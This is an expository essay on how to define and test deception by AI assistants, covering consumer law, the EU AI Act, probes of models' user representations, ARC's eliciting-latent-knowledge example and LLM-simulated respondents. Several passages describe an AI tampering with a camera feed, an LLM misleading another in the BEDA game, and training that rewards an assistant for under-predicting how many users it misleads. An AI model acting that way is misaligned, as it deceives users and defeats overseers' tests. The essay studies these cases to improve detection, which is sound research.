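The ideal reader is a poor description of people, but she provides a standard of rational influence. When a message changes someone's credence, we can ask how far it would have moved an ideal reader who started from the same prior and knew how the sender behaves. The "guilty" result justified a move from 0.3 to 0.5, but the judge who ignored the base rate moved to 0.7, and the extra 0.2 came from that mistake. Similarly, patients should reach the same credence whether they hear that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, so any difference comes from the framing.

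This standard covers only beliefs, so it misses manipulation that works through fear or guilt. It would also permit the original prosecutor's strategy, which got 30 innocent people convicted using only evidence.

The standard also depends on the prior. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, people who follow Bayes' rule can't expect new information to move their own beliefs in a particular direction, but they can expect it to move someone else's that way. If a judge wrongly starts out 60% sure that each defendant is guilty, then after a "guilty" result she will be 78% sure, though only half of the defendants with that result are guilty. She has reasoned correctly from her prior, but someone who knew the true share of guilty defendants could have predicted that she would be overconfident.

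The ideal reader is also a best case, because nobody can learn more from a system's messages alone than someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system chooses them. If she would learn nothing from the assistant that calls everything safe on wool, its answers can't inform any of its users, and a tester can establish this without studying those users. But Marta might not learn much from an assistant's answers even if the ideal reader would.

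Marta doesn't know how often the assistant calls an unsafe product safe. A developer can measure and publish that rate, but she would still have to combine it with the base rate. It would be easier for her if the assistant added that 90 of every 100 products it calls safe on wool are safe. She could use that figure without Bayes' rule, provided her stain remover is typical of the products people ask about.

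## The reasonable person in law

No court expects Marta to know how often a shopping assistant is wrong and allow for it, as an ideal reader would. Courts and regulators have long had to judge deception without access to anyone's mind. They usually choose a reference person, such as "a consumer acting reasonably", and decide how that person would understand the message.

### The consumer acting reasonably

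The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main American agency that acts against misleading advertising. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a company deceives consumers if

1. it makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead them;
2. this would mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
3. the point is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

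The target-belief condition is about an imagined person, so the FTC doesn't have to show that the company actually misled anybody, or find out what Marta believed when she picked up the bottle. The third element resolves the dermatologist case, because a false impression counts only if it is material, meaning likely to change a decision. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and it usually presumes the same of health and safety claims. It also takes people's preferences as given, so it doesn't have to decide whether they want the right things.

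Under this standard, a true statement can be deceptive if it misleads people. The label on Listerine mouthwash had the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the two together gave readers the impression that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. Formal statements that Listerine could not absolutely prevent colds didn't correct that impression. By the same reasoning, a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would probably not excuse a misleading answer.

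A company can also break the rule by creating a false belief that doesn't last. Sales representatives for Encyclopaedia Britannica misrepresented why they were contacting people, and the FTC counted this as deception although customers learned the truth before they bought anything. A survey of customers' beliefs at the end of the conversation would not have detected the deception.

Companies don't have to answer for every misunderstanding. In a 1963 decision, the FTC gave the example that a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but American bakers can still use the name. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. Misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough, though the FTC didn't specify a percentage. If a company aims its message at a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. It would judge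 claims about a cure sold to terminally ill people by how those claims affect them, and an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

American law used to be more protective. According to the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, an appeals court said the law protected a public that included "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous", and before 1983 a practice needed only a "capacity to deceive" to count as deceptive. Critics said the change would make deception harder to prove, and two FTC commissioners dissented from the new statement.

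### The average consumer

The European Union's reference person is the *average consumer*, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" by the standards of her own society, culture and language. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses her as its benchmark. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), the directive prohibits misleading, aggressive or unprofessional practices that cause her to take a "transactional decision", such as buying something, that she would not otherwise have taken.

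When a practice foreseeably affects only a recognisable group of people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, courts judge it by its effect on the average member of that group.

The American standard is mainly about whether someone gets a false impression, and the European one is mainly about whether she makes a different decision. They often lead to the same result, but the European standard can also cover pressure that doesn't change people's beliefs, like the mother's reproaches to her daughter.

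### A loan with insurance attached

Compass Banca, an Italian bank, gave borrowers an insurance contract to sign at the same time as their loan. Some of the insurance had nothing to do with the loan, and borrowers were free to refuse it. But the Italian competition authority argued that borrowers widely saw the two as a single offer (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). In 2019 it fined the bank €4.7 million.

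The FTC never considered this case, but its test would go roughly as follows:

1. *Is the practice likely to mislead?* The FTC considers the whole transaction, so the practice could be misleading even if nobody at the bank called the insurance compulsory. The FTC might want evidence of how borrowers understood the offer.
2. *Is the misunderstanding reasonable?* Someone who gets two contracts together from her bank could reasonably think that she needs both. It wouldn't matter if most borrowers knew better, as long as a significant minority didn't.
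3. *Is it material?* The insurance costs money, and borrowers who knew it was optional might refuse it.

The bank could reply that the paperwork made the insurance optional. A car dealer, Peacock Buick, made this argument in the 1970s, pointing to contracts that indicated buyers didn't need life insurance to get a loan. The FTC rejected it because the dealer's staff had in some cases talked customers into ignoring that warning.

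The European test has different steps:

1. *Is the practice of a prohibited kind?* The Italian authority called it aggressive, which roughly means that it restricted people's freedom to choose through pressure or undue influence.
2. *How would the average consumer react?* The authority thought that offering the contracts together would lead her to treat them as one. It also pointed out that people who need a loan often need it quickly.
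3. *Does this change her decision?* The practice is unfair only if she would otherwise have refused the insurance.

The bank went to court, and Italy's Council of State asked the European Court of Justice whether the law should still treat the average consumer as a perfectly rational economic agent, given what psychologists know about how people decide. The Court replied in November 2024 that the standard had never assumed perfect rationality. The average consumer is only reasonably observant, so cognitive biases can impair their judgement, including biases caused by the way an offer is framed.

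But a bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that the practice, in the particular circumstances, affects the average consumer enough to materially distort her behaviour. A practice that would distort the choices of only a "very credulous or naïve" person is not unfair. According to IPPT's summary, *CJEU* (2025), the Court held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always aggressive, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. Once an authority has shown that a particular trader's practice is unfair, it can require a cooling-off period between the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

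So in principle European law can cover cases that Cohen calls manipulation without deception, like the shop that raises its price and offers a cash discount. In practice, someone would have to show that the framing changed what the average shopper bought. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

### Judges, surveys and the average person

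Neither system requires a judge to measure what people think. The FTC often decides what an advertisement implies by examining the advertisement itself. When that isn't enough, it requires outside evidence, such as expert opinion, customers' testimony or a survey. In one case, it dismissed a complaint that a company had led buyers to think the unmarked craft products it sold in Alaska were handmade by Alaska natives. The FTC refused to infer that belief from the products' appearance, and nobody had shown that buyers held it.

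European judges rely even more on their own sense of the average person. Under the preamble to the 2005 directive, the average consumer test is not a statistical one, and national courts must use their own judgement. However, in *Gut Springenheide* (1998), the egg-label case that is the source of the standard description of the average consumer, the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order a survey or an expert report if it had particular difficulty deciding whether a label was misleading.

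This makes the judge an untested model of people. *The Average Consumer, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the Cognitive Revolution* (Incardona and Poncibò, 2007) argues that the law wrongly treats the average consumer as always attentive, when people's attention often depends on how well they know the product. The example of the voters who didn't check their ballots would support this objection.

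The Compass Banca ruling may lead to more measurement. Suppose 60% of borrowers buy insurance when the bank offers it with the loan, and 20% of similar borrowers buy it when the bank offers it a week later. This would be much better evidence that timing changes decisions than a judge's guess about framing. It would still not settle whether the average borrower is affected, since 20% would buy the insurance either way and 40% would refuse it either way.

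### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has a rule written for AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits supplying or using an AI system if

- it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
- the aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken; and
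- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans distorting people's behaviour in similarly harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Much of this wording comes from consumer law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not legally binding, define impairing an informed decision as substantially reducing someone's ability to decide for herself, so minor influence and lawful persuasion fall outside the ban. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes both bans as concerned with covert influence and its effect on people's cognitive autonomy. The blog Inside Privacy discusses the implications for personalised advertising, which the guidelines don't treat as manipulative in itself.

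| Rule | Whose reaction counts | What the message or system must do | Protection for vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC standard | A consumer acting reasonably | Be likely to mislead her about something that affects her choice | A reasonable member of the targeted group counts instead |
| EU consumer directive | The average consumer | Change her decision, or be likely to | The average member of the vulnerable group counts instead |
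| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A person or group of people | Distort a decision and make significant harm reasonably likely | Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting their vulnerabilities |

Article 5 is much harder to breach than consumer law. If a shop's assistant falsely tells Marta that a stain remover is safe on wool, the FTC standard plainly covers it, because she asked about the one thing that mattered to her choice. Article 5 probably doesn't, because the harm, a ruined jumper, isn't significant. It could apply to a system that uses deceptive techniques to persuade someone with diabetes to replace insulin with a supplement. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the techniques were purposeful and that the person would otherwise have kept taking insulin.

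The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. In June 2026 the EU amended the act with the Digital Omnibus, a package that delays some of the act's requirements. The package also bans "nudifier" apps and keeps the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the act more widely on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). A few days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

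Consumer law is changing as well. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asked for an updated definition of the average consumer. Conventus Law reported that the Dutch regulator ACM had suggested stating that consumers "have limited time and cognitive bandwidth". On 11 November 2026 the Commission then proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the 2005 directive but keep its substance, and would also ban any trader's online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), its test of vulnerability would include any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, so a recently widowed man could qualify whatever his age. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

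### Whether a guarantee should cite the legal person

A developer could promise that its system's answers won't mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Anyone can read the standard and the decisions that interpret it, and argue that an answer breaches it. If the developer disagrees, a regulator or court can settle the matter. If the developer writes its own definition instead, it can revise the definition it has to meet.

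The promise would leave out people who fall below the standard. If 1% of an assistant's ten million users misread an answer that everyone else understands, a court may well treat those 100,000 people like the people who think Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Leaving them out was easier to accept when a company had to show everyone the same advertisement. A chatbot writes a separate reply for each user, so it could make its weakest claims only to the people most likely to believe them.

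The law has some answers to this. The FTC presumes a reading is reasonable if the company intended it, and both systems adjust the reference person when a group is vulnerable. But someone has to discover the targeting first, which is hard when only the recipient sees the messages. Hinrichs and De Hert cite scholars who think the directive can't deal with online services that infer people's weaknesses or even create them.

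The reasonable person is also too vague to compute with. Training a system not to deceive requires a verdict, or preferably a score, for each of a huge number of replies. The law doesn't assign the reasonable consumer a credence that could move from 0.10 to 0.40, as Omar's did, and nobody knows what percentage counts as a significant minority. Courts are also slow. The Italian authority fined Compass Banca in 2019, and the Court of Justice explained how to treat cognitive bias five years later. The ideal Bayesian reader is an alternative standard that can be calculated, but hardly anyone reads that way.

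The best defence of the law's reasonable person is that a guarantee is a promise, and whoever makes a promise has to state what each side is responsible for. Somebody has to decide which people the promise covers, as with Pavel's possible hearers, and also what counts as reasoning well, which data on behaviour can't settle. Setting a legal standard means making both choices in public. Hinrichs and De Hert cite the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who argued in the 1920s that a legal order can't be designed around actual human beings and has to be designed around an imagined person instead.

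A norm can also protect users who have stopped believing an assistant's exaggerations. The exaggerations no longer deceive them, but the norm can still entitle them to take a plain answer at face value. The FTC provides only part of this protection, since it generally allows "puffing", exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But it objected when a company called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

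This defence justifies citing the law's reasonable person in the promise, but the developer still needs evidence about real people to show that it has kept the promise. Suppose a survey finds that 30% of an assistant's users think a £9 monthly subscription is a single payment. When so many people make the same mistake, it is hard for the developer to argue that they were careless and that a reasonable consumer would have understood the price.

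## Using the AI system's own model of its user

To write useful answers, an AI assistant has to guess what users already know and how they will interpret its words. So if 30% of users read a £9 monthly subscription as a single payment, the assistant may well have expected them to. The developer may therefore not have to invent a reasonable consumer or an ideal reader to define deception, because the system may already contain a model of its user.

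This suggests a definition. A system deceives a user *by its own lights* if it represents a claim as false and predicts that its message will leave her believing it. Suppose the assistant's credence that the £9 is a single payment is 0.01, and it predicts that a user who reads "£9" will have a credence of 0.70. The gap of 0.69 measures how much the assistant expects its message to mislead her.

The definition handles several awkward cases well. Under it, Pavel deceives Trofim by saying "To Pinsk" if he expects Trofim to think of Minsk, but not if he expects Trofim to believe him. Mary deceives John although everything she says is true, because she can predict what he will infer. What a speaker foresees is close to what he intends, but not the same. Both physics teachers foresee that their classes will think electrons circle the nucleus like planets, so the definition still needs a list of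 claims that matter, or an exception for teaching.

The system's own model of its user should also become more accurate as systems improve. A more capable assistant might predict Marta better, while the ideal reader's predictions about her will never improve.

*BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition in mathematical form. A speaker performs an *adversarial dialogue act* by stating a fact while at least 1 − ε confident both that it is true and that the hearer doesn't know it. *BEDA* tests this idea in a game where one language model, the keeper, tries to make another, the burglar, open the wrong container. A small separate model estimates what the burglar knows. GPT-4.1-nano succeeded as the keeper in 52.7% of games without these estimates, 59.3% with random ones and 73.3% with real ones. So a model of the hearer helps a system mislead. But the definition ignores what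 the hearer ends up believing, so a teacher who tells a class something new also performs an adversarial act.

### What researchers have found inside models

In 2024, researchers trained probes to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate. The researchers displayed the inferences on a dashboard beside the conversation, where users could change them.

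Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier that only counted fragments of the text scored 92% to 98% on the same conversations, which were role-plays written to reveal the attribute in question. The probes may therefore have picked up the user's wording, so their accuracy doesn't establish whether the chatbot represents its user.

Probes for what the system represents as false, the other half of the definition, do better on this check. Garg re-examined probes that had learned to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. On statements about Spanish translations, these probes were 97% accurate, while a classifier given only the text was at chance.

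There is also evidence that models keep track of what other people believe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Most of the components examined in Mistral-7B, a small open model, carried information only about what was really in the pitcher, but some in the middle layers also showed what Noor believed, with over 80% accuracy.

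To find out whether the model used this information, they *steered* it, pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction while it worked. Pushing towards "true according to Noor but actually false" raised the model's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. Random pushes had almost no effect.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in larger models, including Llama-3-70B. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model marks each character, container and drink as coming first or second. When asked what a character believes, the model uses these marks to find the right drink's position, then looks back to fetch the word.

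They tested this by copying a mark from one story to another. In one story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink. In the other, it was tea, the first drink. When they copied the mark for "first" into the coffee story, the model answered "beer", the first drink in that story. Beer wasn't the right answer in either story, so the model must have followed the mark.

Noor is a character in a story, but deception concerns the person in the conversation. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a personal research post, describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B and 121 factual claims, many of them popular myths, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Simulated users believed each claim, disbelieved it or weren't sure, and then talked about something else for several turns. The post reports that a probe still identified which of the three it was 81.7% of the time, compared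 with 57.9% for a word-counting classifier.

When the model could no longer look back at the user's first message, its accuracy dropped to 38–40%, not far above chance (one in three). This suggests that it rereads what the user wrote rather than keeping a running record of the user's beliefs. Attempts to steer the model's answers by changing its representation of the user's belief were inconclusive.

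Newer work has had more success with steering. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, such as her education or how much she trusts AI, and recorded the probability the models gave each answer. They compressed each model's internal state into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They then adjusted the compression until both copies gave similar answers.

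Editing this compact user model changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user to the chosen value, compared with 21% for steering the raw internal state and 13% for random changes. The edits also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Changing the model's representation of the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

A belief that researchers can decode from a model's internal activity may still have no effect on what the model does. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), researchers decoded beliefs from two models, then inserted different ones to test whether the models' recommendations would follow. One model's recommendations matched the inserted beliefs with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and the other's with only 0.52.

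These studies measure a system's model of who a person is or what she believes now, but the definition requires the system's prediction of what she will believe after a message it hasn't sent yet. An assistant may never make this prediction. It may have learned that "£9" sells better than "£9 a month" without representing why. A definition based on the assistant's own model of its user would not count this as deception.

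### The diamond in the vault

Even if an assistant represents both what is true and what its user will conclude, someone still has to tell the two representations apart. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is hard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making powerful AI systems safe.

In their example, an AI system runs a building's defences to protect a diamond. It considers many plans, predicts what the security camera will show under each, and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and under one of these a robber might take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake picture. The system must represent the tampering somehow, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted the video.

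ARC wants to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that uses its internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can provide correct answers only for simple situations, so the developers train the reporter on those and hope it will be honest about the complicated ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* converts what the system represents into human terms. If the system records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault.
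- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

In simple situations, people judge correctly, so both reporters give the same answers. If the people who provide the training answers ever make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Does the video mislead? |
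|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows a fake picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond safe, camera shows an empty pedestal | Yes | No | Yes |

For its purpose, ARC is right to treat the human simulator as the failure to avoid, since a guard who asks about the diamond wants to know where it is. But a definition of deception needs both reporters, because deception is the difference between their answers. The translator's answers alone don't show whether the person watching the video has been misled. In the subscription example, the translator would answer that the user will pay every month, and the simulator would answer that she expects to pay once.

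The simulator is also easier to train than the translator. Nobody can provide the right answers for a translator in situations people don't understand, but for a simulator the right answer is whatever people conclude, even when they are wrong. Researchers can collect these answers by showing people a message and asking what they believe. The assistant's simulator would have to predict each particular user rather than the average person who labels videos, but that is a problem of getting enough data.

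The danger is that a developer trains a second simulator and mistakes it for a translator. The two simulators will always agree, so the test will show no deception in any row of the table, including the one in which the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake picture.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ideas that would avoid this. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC also described counterexamples to all the main types of proposal.

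### When the accused supplies the yardstick

An obvious objection to this definition is that it judges a system by its own predictions. We wouldn't excuse a salesman who misled his customers because he was sure they had understood him. Asking the system doesn't help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.04 between how models said they would behave in a situation and what they did.

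Under this approach, what counts as false also depends on the system's own beliefs. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, since a single inferred degree of belief helps predict their answers to new questions. But the Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that these beliefs depend on context much more than those of people or animals. A developer who instructs the assistant to play an enthusiastic fan of the product might change what it represents as false, so that the definition no longer counts its claims as deceptive.

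Poor predictions clear a system too. Suppose a regulator allows an assistant to mislead at most 20% of its users about the price:

| | Share of users it predicts will misread the price | Share who do | Deceptive by its own lights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.10 | 0.60 | No |
| Assistant B | 0.30 | 0.15 | Yes |

A hypothetical Assistant A predicts that it will mislead 1,000 of 10,000 users, but it misleads 6,000. Assistant B misleads 1,500. A definition that relies on each assistant's own model of its users counts B as deceptive but not A, so a developer who wants to pass the test has a reason to sell the assistant that understands people less well.

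The best evidence on how well a system predicts its own users comes from *The Hidden Puppet Master*, in which GPT-4o held the conversations and was also one of four models that predicted how far people's beliefs had moved. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real shifts and were off by 14 points out of 100 on average. Its root-mean-square error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average shift for everybody. Giving it people's demographics and personalities didn't help. It underestimated the shifts by 1.3 points on average, which is much less than Assistant A's mistake but in the direction that would make it look better. The other three models did somewhat worse. All four are old by now, and newer ones may be better at this.

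Training could make the assistant's model of its users less accurate. Suppose developers reward an assistant for sign-ups and subtract a penalty equal to the share of users it predicts will misread the price. Vague pricing gets 60% of users to sign up, and clear pricing gets 20%. If the assistant accurately predicts that 60% will misread the vague price and 5% the clear one, vague pricing scores 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 and clear pricing scores 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, so it learns to be clear. But if its prediction for the vague price drifts down to 10%, vague pricing scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Training then rewards the less accurate prediction, while 60% of users still misread the vague price.

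The prediction can only get so bad, because the assistant needs to understand its users to sell to them. The forum post *Language Models Model Us* argues that keeping up a sophisticated deception takes a strong model of the listener. The more worrying possibility is therefore that the assistant keeps an accurate prediction in a form that the penalty doesn't reach. ARC considered a similar problem when some prize entrants suggested penalising any reporter that contains a usable predictor of human behaviour, since that would be a sign of a human simulator. ARC replied that training could produce a simulator so scrambled that nobody could extract the predictor, but that still simulated people as before. ARC looks for worst cases, so this shows only that the penalty might fail, not how often it would.

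### Making the definition harder to cheat

One reply is to use the system's prediction only as evidence against it. People rarely admit to things they didn't do, so an admission is stronger evidence than a denial. If Assistant B predicts that 30% of its users will misread a price and shows them the price anyway, it has at least knowingly risked misleading them. Assistant A's prediction of 10% shouldn't count in its favour.

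To count Assistant A's message as deceptive, the definition needs a standard of negligence. Courts don't accept "I wasn't looking" as an excuse from a driver who hit a cyclist, and a developer shouldn't be able to excuse an assistant on the grounds that it failed to foresee an obvious misunderstanding. Under this standard, a message is deceptive if the system predicted that it would mislead too many people, or if a competent predictor with the same information would have done so. Assistant A fails because anyone who tested the price on users would have expected about 60% to misread it, and Assistant B fails because it predicted that its own message would mislead too many people.

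This brings back the outside human model that the definition was meant to replace, but only to check a sample of the system's predictions. A tester could pick 100 users for whom Assistant A predicted a 10% chance of misreading and ask them what they think they will pay. If the predictions were right, about 10 would get it wrong, give or take 3. If 60 do, the tester knows that the assistant's user model can't clear it of deception, even for the messages she didn't test.

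The other main reply is to read the user model with tools that play no part in training. The assistant in the example learned to lower its prediction because the prediction affected its score. It has no such incentive if developers fit a probe after training and never feed the results back. Retraining every assistant that fails until one passes would also feed the results back, only more slowly. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to read another model's internal activity and predict its behaviour. These decoders can reveal what the other model has inferred about its user.

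Such tools can fail even when no one is trying to fool them. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that explicitly stated facts about the user, as an earlier method had done. The probes scored about 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A developer who tested them only on prompts like the training ones would think they worked almost perfectly. The system may also represent several people's beliefs at once, such as those of the user, her bank and a typical customer, and a probe might pick out the wrong set of beliefs.

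Steering the assistant's user model provides a better test than only reading it. Testers could edit the user model so that it represents her as already knowing that the £9 is monthly, and see what the assistant writes. If it now mentions the monthly charge but leaves it out whenever it represents her as unaware, the omission depends on what it takes her to know, which is much stronger evidence of deception than a probe reading. If it writes "£9" either way, it has probably just learned a habit. The test is like checking whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, except that testers change the dog's picture of its owner and leave the owner as she is.

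An AI system can mislead 60% of its users out of habit, without planning to, so testers still need to find out what users conclude. Surveying people about every message is impractical because a chatbot writes a new one for each user. The cheapest substitute is another language model that plays the user, but *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that models often fail to reproduce how people change their minds. If the second model learned about people from much the same text as Assistant A, it may also predict, as Assistant A does, that only 10% of users will misread the price.

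## Using language models to simulate people

We can find out whether a language model playing the user shares Assistant A's mistake only by comparing it with people. *Simulated respondents* are language models prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. Researchers have compared them with real people many times since 2023, but mostly on survey questions and seldom on what someone believes after a conversation.

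### Making a simulated respondent

The simplest method is to put a profile in the prompt, such as "a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio", and then ask a survey question. Argyle and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2023, using the backgrounds of real survey participants. They found that the results, which they called "silicon samples", reproduced many of the differences between groups of Americans. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), later work found that prompted models distort the spread of opinions and exaggerate effects.

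A richer method is to interview the person first. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. (A different Park led the survey *AI Deception*.) The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words long, into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They also built simulations from each person's survey answers, leaving out the questions they wanted to predict. The latest version of the study, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5.

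The method that takes the most resources is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on records of what people chose or answered. The model then learns from many people's behaviour instead of relying on a description of one person.

### How often the simulations are right

Park and colleagues asked participants questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and repeated them two weeks later. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. No simulation can be expected to do much better than that, so researchers often report a simulation's accuracy as a percentage of this consistency rate. An early version of the interview method became well known for reaching 85% by this measure.

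That result is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the most common answer reaches 75%. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the 75% from guessing and people's own consistency each method closes.

| Method | Answers correct | Progress from commonest answer to own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | – |
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
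| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

So a profile is barely better than guessing, and an interview closes half the gap. Interviews help partly because they sometimes contain the answer. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts state the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. But an interview can't contain a person's reaction to a sales pitch that nobody has written yet.

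The simulations were worse at predicting how people acted. Participants played five economic games for real money, making decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. No prompted simulation predicted their choices better than guessing the average for everyone. The interviews and surveys didn't help, and the simulated players were too rational, choosing the highest-paying option more often than people do. Fine-tuning reduced the error a little, but the fine-tuned model predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

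A model's consistency with itself is even weaker evidence that it simulates people accurately, because a model can give the same wrong answers every time. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked 30 simulated respondents the same questions 20 times, and 23 of the 31 models tested were at least as consistent as real people who take a survey twice.

### What gets lost in the crowd

Simulated groups tend to give answers that are too uniform. With demographic profiles, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.70 times that of real people's answers, and with interviews and surveys it was 0.87 times.

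This matters for a guarantee about how many people a system misleads, because the people it misleads worst are at the edge of the distribution. Suppose that after reading a message, 10,000 users have an average credence of 0.40 in some falsehood, and that their credences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. About 228 of them will be more than 70% sure of the falsehood. A simulation with the right average but only 0.70 of the true standard deviation would predict about 21 such users, and one with 0.87 of it would predict about 108.

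Simulations also exaggerate how strongly people respond in experiments. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments, on topics such as how a person's intentions affect how much others blame them. The simulated effects were larger than the real ones by a median factor of 8.2 with profiles and 4.9 with interviews and surveys. In one experiment where the real participants showed no significant effect, simulations based on profiles showed a significant positive effect and those based on surveys showed a significant negative one.

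The effect of a message on a reader's belief is the same sort of quantity, so simulations may exaggerate it too. That could make a system look more misleading than it is, but it could equally make a correction look more effective than it is. A line of small print saying "billed monthly" might clear up the misunderstanding about the £9 subscription for nearly all simulated users but few real ones. The simulations that used both interviews and surveys did get the relative sizes of the five effects roughly right (a correlation of 0.92), so they may help a tester decide which messages to try on people first, although five experiments are not many.

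Profiles also push simulations towards a stereotype. Simulations that used profiles agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person only 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys added, they agreed with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

Differences in accuracy between groups were fairly small. With profiles, the gap between the political groups that were easiest and hardest to predict was 7.9 percentage points. With interviews and surveys it was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered when asked again. Gaps between men and women were under one point. Religious attendance was the only category where richer information widened the gap, from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The participants were all Americans who answered in English, so these results don't show how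 well the method works elsewhere.

### Situations the model hasn't seen

Chatbots constantly write new messages, so a simulated reader is useful only if it can handle situations outside its training data. Centaur is the most ambitious attempt at this. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. About 60,000 people took part, making more than ten million choices in tasks such as picking between slot machines with unknown payouts.

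The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choices these people made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for each task. Centaur kept its advantage when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. It also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although the researchers had deliberately left logic out of the training data.

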